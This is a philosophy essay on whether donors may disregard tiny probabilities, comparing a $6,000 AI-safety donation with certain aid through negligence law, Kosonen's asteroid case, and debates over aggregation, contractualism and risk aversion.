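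Under Martin Smith's theory, whether a donor may ignore a small chance of helping also depends on how the donation might help. If a funder backs a thousand plausible research projects and expects one of them to produce the crucial safety technique, each project is like a raffle ticket, and the donor may not ignore its chance of success. If the donation could help only through a series of coincidences, it is more like the drive past the embassies. Two donations with the same one-in-a-billion chance could therefore be treated differently, which is odd if what matters is how much they help, but fits the common feeling that some long shots are real attempts and others are fantasies.

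### Reasonable care

Courts have long had to decide which small risks people may disregard. Someone is negligent, roughly, if they fail to take a reasonable precaution against harming others. In *United States v Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away, Judge Learned Hand wrote the idea as a formula. A precaution is owed if

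B < P × L

where B is now the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability. Suppose a handrail would lower the chance of a $1 million injury by one in a thousand. P × L is $1,000, so a shopkeeper owes customers a $400 handrail but not a $1,500 one. If the rail lowered the chance by only one in a million, P × L would be $1, and the shopkeeper would still owe them a 50-cent warning sticker. The formula contains no threshold.

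For many people, the popular story of the Ford Pinto shows what is wrong with this approach. Simons, in *Negligence*, works through the figures while warning that the story is largely a myth. In the story, strengthening the fuel tanks of 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would have cost $137.5 million. It would have prevented 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires, valued at $49.5 million in total, so the manufacturer didn't do it. That total assumes a life is worth $200,000; at about $690,000, the benefits would have exceeded the cost. But many critics object to weighing deaths against dollars at all.

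Non-consequentialists have offered other accounts of what care requires. Simons (2007), in *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis and Tradeoffs*, discusses an example that the legal scholar Gregory Keating adapted from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Equipment has fallen on a technician during a World Cup broadcast, and the technician will die unless the station interrupts the programme for half an hour. Keating thinks the station must do so however many viewers it disappoints, because no amount of inconvenience spread across many people adds up to a death. Simons contrasts this with speed limits, where most people accept some additional deaths so that everyone can travel faster. He rejects both simple cost-benefit analysis and a ban on all such trade-offs, and argues that the Hand test is flexible enough to include considerations of fairness.

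One of those considerations is the purpose of taking the risk. Simons describes Amy, who speeds to hospital with a child she reasonably believes needs emergency care, and Beatrice, who speeds to a business meeting because missing it would delay a health programme, and several people might die as a result. Amy seems justified and Beatrice doesn't, even though Beatrice's trip may save more lives. So a good expected result doesn't always entitle you to endanger other people.

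Another way to depart from Hand is to give extra weight to the people at risk. Adler, drawing on the philosopher David McCarthy, supposes that you may impose a risk only if its expected benefits exceed the expected harm by some multiple. A polluting process might save $70 million a year but kill ten more people than a cleaner one. If each death counts as a $6 million loss, the benefits are only 7/6 of the harm, which is surely too small a multiple. If the danger falls by a factor of 100 and the savings stay the same, the benefits are about 117 times the harm, and the process may be permissible. But if the savings also fall by a factor of 100, the ratio is back to 7/6 and the process is wrong again, even though nobody faces a risk above one in a million. This account protects people's rights without a threshold, and the bomb is wrong under it because its only benefit is a thrill.

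English judges reached something close to this in two cases. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and it struck Bessie Stone on the road outside. Balls had reached the road only about six times in roughly thirty years. The House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent, because a reasonable person could have disregarded so small a risk. Lord Reid added that the difficulty of preventing the risk didn't matter, and that a club that couldn't play without creating a substantial risk shouldn't play there at all. This sounds like a threshold, though he thought the seriousness of a possible injury mattered as well as its likelihood.

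In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), a ship had spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire and damaged two other vessels. Oil of this kind is hard to ignite on water, so the risk was small. The Privy Council nevertheless held the ship's charterers liable, in an opinion also by Lord Reid. He said that a reasonable person would neglect even a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. Here the engineer could have stopped the leak at no cost, and doing so would have saved valuable oil. *Bolton* remained good law because the club did have a good reason to carry on. Courts that follow *The Wagon Mound* are therefore less willing to excuse a small risk when preventing it would have cost little, as Lundgren and Stefánsson's playground example would lead us to expect.

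### Risks that other people create

The ship's engineer had to prevent an unlikely fire because doing so was easy, but his own ship was spilling the oil. His duty may therefore not extend to everyone who could easily reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Simons limits his discussion of negligence mainly to cases in which people create the danger themselves. Courts in the common-law tradition generally don't require a passer-by to rescue a stranger, even when it would be easy.

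The passer-by may have a moral duty to rescue even if the law doesn't impose one. As Simons notes, some non-consequentialists accept such a duty but think that enforcing it would interfere too much with people's freedom to pursue their own ends. There is also a moral difference between imposing a harm and declining to prevent one. Factory owners who save money by refusing to fit a filter make the neighbours breathe smoke from their own factory, while somebody across town who declines to buy the filter imposes nothing on the neighbours.

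The two multipliers capture this difference because one gives extra weight to the person at risk and the other to the person who could protect them. Suppose you can spare a stranger a one-in-a-million risk of death. If we value a life at $6 million, the expected loss is $6. If you are creating the risk, and its benefits must be at least ten times the expected harm, you owe any precaution that costs less than $60. If somebody else is creating it, and you must help only when the good you do is at least 100 times your sacrifice, you owe no more than six cents. These multipliers are invented, but any two greater than one would leave a gap between what you owe in each case.

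In practice, you can also usually limit the risks you impose by acting more carefully or less often, but that doesn't limit the risks other people create. A person who had to remove each of those risks whenever the Hand test favoured it might never do anything else.

How much a small probability matters therefore depends partly on whose decision it is. An engineer at an AI company who notices that a cheap test would slightly reduce the chance of a disaster is in much the same position as the engineer on the *Wagon Mound*, and can't dismiss the test merely because the disaster is unlikely. A teacher considering a $6,000 donation to fund the same test also has a reason to act, which no probability threshold has removed. But the teacher's reason is one of beneficence, and the teacher's own costs count much more heavily against it. That changes if the donation might itself increase the danger,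 because the teacher would then also be imposing a risk.

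## Whether to count one person's effect or the whole effort's

If a $6,000 donation to AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion, a million such donations might lower it by one in a thousand. One in a billion is far below Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000, but one in a thousand is well above it. So anyone who wants to ignore tiny probabilities must first decide whether to count one donor's effect or the combined effect of everyone working on the problem.

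### Many shots at an asteroid

The philosopher Petra Kosonen describes a case in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) where considering only your own effect leads to disaster. An asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many people each control a defence system that has a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid and costs a little to fire. If enough of them fire, at least one will almost certainly hit it.

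Suppose 3 million operators each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of stopping the asteroid. If all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. But any one shot will almost certainly make no difference. If every operator ignores chances of one in a million, each sees a small burden and no benefit in firing, so nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

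Derek Parfit called this kind of situation an Each-We Dilemma, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but together they do worse by those standards. All the operators want to save the Earth, so the problem isn't selfishness.

Kosonen proposes a principle she calls Collective Difference-Making, under which you should take other people's choices into account and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. You might do this by lowering your threshold for what counts as non-negligible until such dilemmas disappear, or by treating everyone's choices as if you faced them all yourself, one after another.

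Kosonen's argument works whether or not the remedy is right. If it is right, donors to AI safety can't dismiss their small individual chances, because together they have a reasonable chance. If it is wrong, people who ignore small chances will let the asteroid hit, which is a good reason not to ignore such chances. Kosonen is defending longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most, but the argument applies equally well when the people at risk are alive today.

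Ignoring small differences in probability can also make a donor's ranking of the options circular. In another of Kosonen's examples, the threshold is an implausibly high 2% and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%. A malaria charity would save two lives. A pure AI safety project would lower the risk to 3%, and a mixed project would lower it to 4% and save one life. The pure project beats the malaria charity because a difference of two percentage points counts. The malaria charity beats the mixed project because a one-point difference doesn't count and saving two lives is better than saving one. But the mixed project beats the pure one, because it saves a life and the one-point difference between them doesn't count.

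One reader, commenting on *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, asks why anyone should care about the collective probability. You can't choose what everyone else does, so a plan in which they all fire is not one of your options. The reader also doubts that it matters much whether a rule would have bad results if everyone followed it. A utilitarian who judges each act separately can say this fairly comfortably, but it is harder for the many non-consequentialists who test a moral principle by asking what would happen if everyone accepted it.

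### Whose chances to add together

Kosonen mentions several reasons why a group's chance might matter to its members. Dietz holds that groups can have reasons to act even if their members have never coordinated, and such group reasons might give each member a reason to do their part. A rule-consequentialist, who follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, would presumably fire at the asteroid. So might someone who accepts evidential decision theory, on which you should choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen. If the other operators think much as you do, your firing is evidence that they will fire too. This argument gives a donor little reason to give if their choice is weak evidence of what other donors will do.

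She also admits problems with the principle. It isn't clear who belongs in the group, and she asks about small children, animals and intelligent aliens. If you leave out distant aliens who are each shooting at asteroids heading for their own planets, you can end up in an Each-We Dilemma with them. If you include them, what you should do here depends on what is happening in another galaxy, and you can't know how many of them there are. With enough agents in the group, you might never ignore a small chance.

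Adding people doesn't always improve the group's chances, either. Even if a vast crowd pays Pascal's mugger, the chance that any of them gets the reward stays tiny, because the mugger either has magical powers or doesn't. Kosonen therefore pools chances only when they are sufficiently independent. Safety donors who all fund the same technique are a little like the crowd, because they all fail if the technique can't work. Donors who back many different approaches are more like the operators in the asteroid case, because their chances of success are more independent.

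### Seat belts and votes

Kokotajlo (2018) warns that it is hard to find a view that undermines efforts to protect the long-term future without also undermining voting, wearing seat belts and building safer nuclear reactors. Seat belts are the easiest of these to defend. Suppose a belt has a one-in-ten-million chance of saving your life on any one trip. Over 50,000 trips, the chance is about one in 200, and because you take all the trips yourself, you can decide once to wear a belt on every one. A donor can also add up their own gifts, but giving $6,000 a year for 40 years, with a one-in-a-billion chance each time, comes to only one in 25 million. To get above a plausible threshold, the donor would have to count other people's gifts, which they don't control.

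Voting is a closer comparison. People usually defend it by pointing to its expected benefits. If your vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make 60 million people $100 better off each, the expected benefit is $600. That seems worth an hour in a queue, but if you ignore chances that small, you would count no benefit at all.

Shelly Kagan extended this defence to other collective problems. If a shop orders chickens in batches of 25, your purchase has roughly a one-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so on average it leads to one more chicken being ordered. Julia Nefsky objected that some collective harms may have no such trigger. In Parfit's case of the Harmless Torturers, a thousand people each press a button that increases a victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, but there may be no single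 press that makes the pain noticeably worse.

This difficulty matters less for AI. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, so a contribution can have a small chance of preventing it, even if nobody could ever identify which one did. Kosonen notes that Nefsky herself doubted whether a case like the asteroid, where each person has a small chance of success whatever the others do, counts as a collective harm case.

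Nefsky also thinks a vote can help without making a difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a Clinton supporter who sees her vote as real progress toward electing Clinton, even though it almost certainly won't change the result. In Kosonen's summary of Nefsky's later account, an act can help in this way if the outcome could still go either way, if it could depend partly on whether enough people act, and if enough people may or may not do so. Donors to AI safety seem to meet these conditions. James Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, argues that the account gives problematic results in some cases, and that if we have a reason to act when we seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the one Nefsky identifies. Even if Nefsky is right, a donor can't tell from the three conditions whether the reason to help is strong enough to demand $6,000 or only an hour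 in a queue.

### What the group's chance demands of each member

One way to measure how strong each member's reason is is to divide the group's success equally. If 3 million operators have a 95% chance of saving 8 billion people, each operator's share is about 2,500 expected lives. But if the others are all going to fire anyway, your shot matters only if they all miss and you hit. The chance of that is about one in 20 million, which is worth about 400 expected lives. Suppose you could instead be certain of rescuing 1,000 people from a sinking ship. If you go by your share, you should fire at the asteroid, but more people can be expected to live if you go to the ship.

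Parfit made this point with a hundred trapped miners. Four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises a lift. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people on your own. Your share of the miners' rescue would be 25 lives, but if you join it, the ten die and no additional miners are saved.

So a good chance that the group will succeed can show that your contribution is worth considering, but it is a poor measure of how much you must sacrifice. The multiplier view measures that by how much your own contribution raises the chance of success. Someone who thinks that members of a group owe each other a fair contribution could add a further reason to contribute, but its strength would have to come from fairness, not from counting the same lives once for every member.

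If nobody else fires at the asteroid, your shot has its full one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone, about twenty times its chance when they all fire, so you have more reason to fire. Yet Kosonen accepts that, under Collective Difference-Making, an operator should fire if enough others face the same choice but not if nobody else does, which seems backwards.

She also leaves open whether the others must actually act or only face the choice. If they only need to face it, you have to act on the group's 95% chance even when the others have all decided to stay at home and that chance doesn't exist. If they need to act, the principle lets anyone who expects the others to stay at home do the same. If everyone expects this, the asteroid hits even though everyone has followed the principle, so the dilemma returns. The proportional account avoids both problems because it counts each operator's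 chance, however small. I therefore think the asteroid case is a more persuasive argument against ignoring small chances than for acting on the group's chance.

Some collective efforts need a minimum number of people. If a flood wall needs a thousand sandbags and only fifty people will bring one, carrying yours is pointless, but if 999 are already in place, yours keeps the water out. A political campaign for AI regulation may be more like the wall, while separate research projects are more like shots at the asteroid. So if other people refuse to help, you may lose your reason to join the campaign but have a stronger reason to fund the research.

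### What a billion dollars might buy

Kosonen's figure for what safety money achieves is more cautious than option C's. It comes from estimates by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe in the next hundred years at no less than 0.1%, and suppose that $1 billion of spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. This gives

0.001 × 0.01 = 1/100,000

If smaller sums have proportional effects, $6,000 lowers the risk by six in 100 billion. Among 8 billion living people, that saves 0.48 lives in expectation, fewer than the one life saved by option A or the two saved by option B. Kosonen calls the figure conservative, partly because it is based on a risk of 0.1%, while the median expert estimate she cites is 5%, though that estimate has no time limit.

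Some newer work assumes that money achieves much less. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considered, even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States, Stanford GSB (2026) puts this at more than $310 billion a year. But in his baseline model, spending an entire year's GDP lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. Since that GDP is about $31 trillion, each $1 billion lowers the risk by an average of about one in 12 million.

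| Assumption | Reduction in risk per $1 billion | Expected lives saved by $6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 1 in 12 million | 0.004 |
| Kosonen's conservative figure | 1 in 100,000 | 0.48 |
| Enough to match option B | 1 in 24,000 | 2 |
| Original option C | 1 in 6,000 | 8 |
| 5% risk, of which $1 billion removes 1% | 1 in 2,000 | 24 |

Jones can recommend so much spending because he values a life at about $10 million. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* points out that some charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less. A government may have good reason to spend billions protecting its own citizens from AI even when a donor could save more people by fighting malaria.

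The estimates in the table differ by a factor of about 6,000, and better evidence may be hard to get. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to estimate what spending on these interventions achieves, calls randomised trials impossible and rates direct estimates of the reduction in risk only as a "maybe". It recommends estimating intermediate outputs instead.

Counting future people can reverse the ranking even on Kosonen's conservative figure. The $6,000 donation would match option B if about 33 billion lives were at stake, those of everyone now alive plus about 25 billion future people. A steady population of 11 billion with 80-year lives would add those future people in about 180 years. Kosonen also considers a future of 87,000 years with 12 trillion people, based on the risk of extinction from natural causes. The donation would then save about 720 lives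 in expectation. A donor who thinks we have no duty to bring possible people into existence can't use those lives to show that C is better than B, and has to rely on the estimates in the table.

### What a six-week delay might buy

People can also try to reduce the risk by slowing AI development. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

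The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) reports a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. A company can lose six weeks on one model without moving the date much because other research continues during the delay.

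A different kind of delay might achieve more. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

These estimates measure time, not how much the extra time lowers the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a year's delay would lower that probability by one percentage point, with every day contributing equally. Two and a half days would then lower it by about one in 15,000, saving more than 500,000 lives in expectation. But if researchers need another six months to finish a crucial safety technique, two and a half days might achieve nothing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many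 years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, because the US lead over China is much shorter than that. If so, even a leading AI company's decision to slow down may help only if many others act too.

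## Certain aid for one person against a tiny chance for everyone

A small cut in the risk of catastrophe, whether it comes from money or from delay, slightly improves each person's chance of survival. Option C, the $6,000 donation to AI safety, raises that chance by one in a billion for each of 8 billion people. Option A saves one person near you for certain. The choice between them depends on whether we may add the small chances together across people.

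With a multiplier of 100, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving one stranger can require you to give up about a hundredth of a second of your time. If these chances add up over 8 billion people, C can require about 3.2 years. At $100 a day, losing $6,000 is like losing 60 days, so the gift is then a duty, at least for someone who hasn't already given a lot. If the chances don't add up, you have almost no reason to make the gift, and the reason to choose A is a billion times as strong.

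### Why some harms don't add up

As with the technician trapped during the World Cup broadcast, many people think no amount of inconvenience can outweigh a death. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) gives the example of a driverless train about to run over an unconscious man. A bystander who can stop the train must do so, however many passengers will be late.

Non-consequentialists usually give two reasons for not adding up the passengers' delays. First, if a million passengers each lose ten minutes, the total is 19 years, but no single person loses 19 years. Second, telling the man he must die so that others can arrive on time doesn't take seriously what he stands to lose.

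Some philosophers refuse to add up benefits to different people at all. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, explains the strictest view through a case from John Taurek. Six people need a drug, and one of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the others needs only a fifth of it. Taurek argued that saving the five would be better for each of them and worse for David, but no one experiences the total, so the number of people saved doesn't matter. The malaria charity in option B saves two people and option A saves only one, but on this view that difference gives you no reason to prefer B.

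Partial aggregation is a compromise in which many somewhat smaller harms can together outweigh a serious one, but trivial harms never can. You might save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death, but you may not let someone die to prevent headaches, however many there are. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. You then add up the relevant claims, giving stronger ones more weight.

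So we need to know whether a one-in-a-billion risk of death is more like quadriplegia or more like a headache. Unlike a headache, it is a small chance of a serious harm. A benefit can be spread thinly by giving each person very little, or by giving each person a small chance of a lot. Pummer calls the second "risky diffusion" in *The Rules of Rescue* and treats it separately. There is a good case for doing so, because if a million people each avoid an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, on average one person lives who would have died, whereas if they each avoid a minute's delay, nobody escapes anything serious.

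### Curran's argument against the tiny chance

When the outcome is uncertain, we can assess people's claims in two main ways. Ex ante assessment is based on how much an option improves each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Ex post assessment is based on what happens to people in each possible outcome, whoever they turn out to be. A *Summary* of an earlier version of Curran's paper illustrates the difference with five doses of medicine. Bernard will die unless he gets all five. Five other people could have one dose each, and exactly one of them will die without it, but nobody knows which. Ex ante, Bernard's certain death outweighs each of the others' one-in-five risks. Ex post, one person dies either way, so the claims are equal.

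Curran argues that neither approach favours efforts to prevent a catastrophe. In the main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die, or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, each of whom has a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe during their lifetime. His donation to the research would halve that risk. In expectation, the research would save 50 people, 40 more than the treatment.

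Ex ante, each patient gains almost a 100% chance of life and each citizen gains 0.00005%, so the patients have much stronger claims if you only compare individuals. Someone who accepts partial aggregation must also decide whether the citizens' claims are relevant. Curran uses a test based on Alex Voorhoeve's work: a smaller harm is relevant to a larger one only if you could permissibly refuse to suffer the smaller harm yourself to save someone else from the larger one. You may refuse to become quadriplegic to save a stranger's life, but you may not refuse to get a headache. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. He must cross, even though there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. By this test, then, a tiny risk of death is no more relevant than a headache when someone else's life is at stake.

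Considering each person's risk separately can justify an act that kills several people, because many tiny risks add up. Suppose you could save the choking child only by exposing everyone on Earth to an independent one-in-a-billion risk of death. Each person, considered alone, would have to accept that risk for the child's sake, but about eight people would die.

Ex post assessment avoids this result because it counts the eight deaths, whoever suffers them. It would also favour Arthur's research if each citizen's risk were independent, since he could then expect to save about 50 people. But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or no one, so the research has only a one-in-two-million chance of saving anybody. Curran therefore counts 100 million claims against death, but discounts each by 99.99995%. Arthur can't justify letting the patients die by telling them he expects to save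 50 others, because he is almost certain that he won't save anyone.

The same goes for option C. If it removed independent risks, it would save eight people on average, with only about a one-in-3,000 chance of saving nobody. But the risk is shared, so C will almost certainly save nobody, and Curran's argument favours A. C improves each person's chances only one five-hundredth as much as Arthur's research does.

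Ex post claims can rest on harms that probably won't happen, and a reader of the *Summary* asked why people should have such claims unless the harm actually occurs. Curran replied that waiting to find out wouldn't help anyone decide, and that without the discount we would get absurd results. For example, it would be wrong to cure a horrid migraine if doing so carried a one-in-100-billion risk of killing a bystander.

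Curran also considers whether we could first decide which claims are relevant and then discount them. The citizens' claims would then count, since they too face death. But suppose a new flight path would save many passengers time while creating a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If we compare death with delay before discounting, the passengers' claims don't count, and the airline would never be permitted to use the route.

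Another objection is that Arthur's case starts with a very small risk, while the chance of an AI catastrophe may be much higher. Curran replies that the claims are weak because the donation changes the risk so little. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9.9999999% gives each person the same improvement as lowering it from one in a billion to zero. Curran allows that people already in great danger might have stronger claims to a given improvement, which could strengthen the case for C a little. But each claim would have to become a billion times stronger to match the claim of the person in A.

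### Francis's reply

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, accepts partial aggregation but reaches the opposite conclusion. In Francis's central case, there is a one-in-10,000 chance that 8 million New Yorkers will all be killed, and 100 Texans face certain death. You can remove the risk to the New Yorkers or save the Texans. Protecting the New Yorkers saves 800 people in expectation, and Francis thinks you should do it, even though it will almost certainly save nobody.

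The argument starts with an easier case. A lottery will kill exactly 800 of the 8 million New Yorkers, chosen at random, and you can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Surely you should save the 800. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, so risks that small must count when weighed against Ted's certain death.

Francis then adds the principle that whether your claim is relevant, and how strong it is, can't depend on how many other people would benefit along with you. So a New Yorker's claim would be just as relevant if nobody else were in the lottery. It would also stay relevant if the New Yorkers would either all live or all die. That is the situation in the central case, and 800 expected deaths outweigh 100.

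Someone who assesses claims ex post will reject the principle, because ex post it matters a great deal whether the risks are independent. Francis argues that this is a mistake. Suppose 99 million people must each take one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. You can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. Ex post, there is a 99% chance of a death, so the broken fingers are irrelevant and you must stop the lottery. Now suppose only Bill has to take a ticket. Preventing the broken fingers is clearly permissible, just as you may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital despite the tiny risk to pedestrians. Bill's danger is the same in both cases. If the fingers count against his claim when he is alone but not when he is in a crowd, then his claim is stronger because of other people's claims,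 which opponents of adding claims together said should not happen.

Francis's solution separates how hard a claim is to rule out from how well it can rule out others, which philosophers usually treat as one thing. A small risk of death is as hard to rule out as death itself, so it is always relevant to a certain death. But it has very little power to rule out other claims, so Bill's ticket can't rule out a broken finger. When we add up the relevant claims, each counts in proportion to the person's expected loss. On this view, C beats A by eight expected lives to one.

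Suppose one randomly chosen Californian will die unless you help, and everyone in Texas will get a migraine unless you help them instead. Each Californian has only a tiny risk of dying, so on this view the migraines are still relevant, and with enough Texans you should prevent them rather than the death. Yet much of the appeal of partial aggregation was that it ruled out this sort of trade.

Francis defends the result by pointing to in-flight entertainment systems. They account for roughly 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy, and air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. If they cause a matching share of the pollution, making them kills 100 to 330 people a year. Few people think we obviously must stop making them. The point is fair for many ordinary products, though people may also tolerate these deaths because they have never thought about them. Anyone who still finds the migraine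 result unacceptable can reject Francis's principle, but then needs another explanation of why a crowd's headaches can't together outweigh a death.

### Malaria nets and contractualism

Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* applies the ex ante approach to charity. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. Contractualism, in T. M. Scanlon's version, holds that an act is wrong if you can't justify it to each person it affects.

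The argument has three steps. First, contractualists should prevent a few grave harms rather than any number of tiny ones. Second, they should also reduce a large risk to a few people rather than tiny risks of the same harm to any number of people. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. Helping the 200 would save two people in expectation, four times as many as helping Amy, but Amy's claim probably takes priority. Third, nets improve some people's chances far more than work on extinction risk improves anyone's. So if contractualists must give to one of the two, they should give to nets.

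Readers objected that the second step undermines the conclusion. One imagined that Mary will die of a rare disease unless she gets a treatment costing $1 billion, or about $3 from each American. The same money could buy over 300 million nets, at roughly $3 each, and save a huge number of lives. But no single person can expect to gain as much from a net as Mary does from her treatment. Another reader imagined two missiles, one of which will certainly kill Bob, who is alone in a field, while the other will kill 1,000 unknown people somewhere in the world's large cities. If you can shoot down only one, the ex ante view implies that you should save Bob.

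The problem also arises for our $6,000, which buys 2,000 nets at $3 each. If they save two people on average, each net has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving someone. That is a million times the chance C offers each person, but a thousandth of the chance A offers. So if we rank B above C for this reason, we must also rank A above B, even though B will probably save more people.

Bob Fischer, who co-wrote the piece, called this problem "bad but not a dealbreaker". He said the piece aimed to show what follows if you give contractualism some weight, and that we could apply contractualism only to options philanthropists already take seriously. That would exclude Mary's treatment, but not option A, since plenty of people give to someone they know. Another reader suggested treating all risks of death as relevant to one another, however small. That would favour the nets over Mary's treatment,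 but it is essentially Francis's view, and it makes C's chances count too.

| Approach | A or B? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|
| Add everything | B | C |
| Partial aggregation, ex ante | A | A |
| Partial aggregation, ex post (Curran) | B | A |
| Partial aggregation (Francis) | B | C |

The ex post approach therefore best suits a donor who prefers malaria nets both to helping one neighbour and to AI safety. It counts the two lives B can be expected to save while giving little weight to the one-in-a-billion chance in C. But the donor still has to explain why Bill's claim should be stronger when he is in a crowd.

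### Volcanoes and whole programmes

Curran's position also seems to rule out many sensible precautions. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a city of 10 million people beneath a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would make them safe, but it would use up the money needed to save Donald, who is dying in a distant city. The project would save 5,000 people in expectation, and governments seem obliged to deal with such risks. Yet each resident's claim is tiny, and the project will almost certainly save nobody.

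Curran's first answer is to assess a programme of precautions as a whole. If 2,000 cities face independent risks of this size, there is about a 63% chance that at least one volcano will erupt, and with 6,000 cities the chance is about 95%. Someone who protects them all can reasonably expect to save lives. Curran points out two weaknesses in this answer. A strict contractualist can't treat a 70% chance of saving someone as equal to a certainty, although partial aggregation would help. The answer could also justify a useless project simply because it was added to a successful programme.

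The second answer is that the probability is low for a different reason in each case. We know that evacuation plans and earthquake-resistant buildings work, and they may save nobody this year only because there may be no disaster. Over a long enough period, they very probably will save people. With catastrophes in the far future, we don't know whether our efforts will do anything, and a longer period doesn't change that. Curran also thinks it would take an impractical number of such efforts before we could expect one to succeed.

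If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, even a programme that removed the whole risk would have only a 10% chance of saving anyone, a limit the volcano programme doesn't face. But under partial aggregation, the claims may become relevant long before the programme is likely to succeed. With a multiplier of 100, you need not accept more than a 1% risk of death to save a stranger. So by the test Curran uses, reducing someone's risk of death by more than one percentage point could be relevant to another person's certain death. At option C's rate, a reduction that large would cost about $60 billion. Eight billion people would then have relevant claims in favour of the spending, enough to outweigh a great many certain deaths.

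So a government or a group of very large funders could have a strong reason to do the work, while each of the ten million donors who might jointly pay for it has almost none. Defenders of partial aggregation should find this uncomfortable, since the money does the same good either way. The $60 billion also depends on C's hopeful figures being right, and on Jones's baseline even a year's US GDP would not be enough.

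### When the people at risk are alive now

Curran's papers are about longtermism, but the citizens in Arthur's case are alive today. Their claims are still weak because his donation changes their chances so little, so restricting the argument to living people doesn't answer Curran's objection, though it does make a difference in other ways.

Living people clearly have claims, but before we can say the same of distant descendants, we have to settle whether people can complain about a choice that also affects whether they will ever exist. Curran sets this question aside and assumes they can. Rethink Priorities discounts their claims further, because any particular possible person has only a tiny chance of being born, even if we know who the parents will be.

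We may also be able to do more for living people. Curran thinks we can make only tiny differences mainly because we can't control the very far future, but advanced AI may arrive within a few decades, and a law or a technical discovery might affect it substantially. Rethink Priorities concedes that AI safety work would beat global poverty work, even for a contractualist, if the risk to living people were high enough and the work lowered it by enough. It cites one in 10,000 as a common assumption about what efforts against extinction might achieve. That is a tenth of the chance that a net offers, and a $6,000 donation could achieve much less.

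However, counting only living people weakens the case for adding, especially if the catastrophe is decades away, because some of them will have died of other causes by then. Moreno, discussing a philanthropist choosing between nets and AI research, similarly points out that people who will die of malaria within a year can't benefit from preventing a later AI catastrophe. Francis's view therefore favours C over A only if the donation achieves enough, which on Kosonen's conservative figure it doesn't.

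### Disliking risk on other people's behalf

Perhaps a helper can accept that C saves eight times as many people in expectation and still prefer A because it is safer. Many of us would rather have a sure $1 million than a one-in-a-hundred chance of $200 million. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows such caution to be rational even if the larger prize would be worth 200 times as much to you. You value a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding the possible improvements, each weighted by less than its probability. For example, a cautious person might square the probability. An even chance of saving two people instead of none would then be worth 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 lives, so saving one person for certain would be better.

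If you apply this to the number of people your own gift saves, C looks far worse than A. Its value is (1/1,000,000,000)² × 8 billion, or eight billionths of a life, compared with one life for A.

But you could apply the same caution to how things turn out for everyone. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, there is already a 90% chance of avoiding it, and C raises that chance by one in a billion. Squaring the two probabilities and multiplying the difference by 8 billion gives

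(0.900000001² − 0.9²) × 8 billion ≈ 14.4 lives

C is now worth more than the eight lives it saves in expectation, while A is still worth at most one. Caution gives more weight to avoiding the worst outcome, which here is the catastrophe. With this way of weighting probabilities, the advantage would disappear if the catastrophe were more likely than not.

The second calculation seems more appropriate for someone who dislikes risk on other people's behalf. The people in danger want to survive, and it makes no difference to them who saves them. A helper who is afraid of having achieved nothing is understandably worried about their own record, but that isn't caution on behalf of the people who might die.

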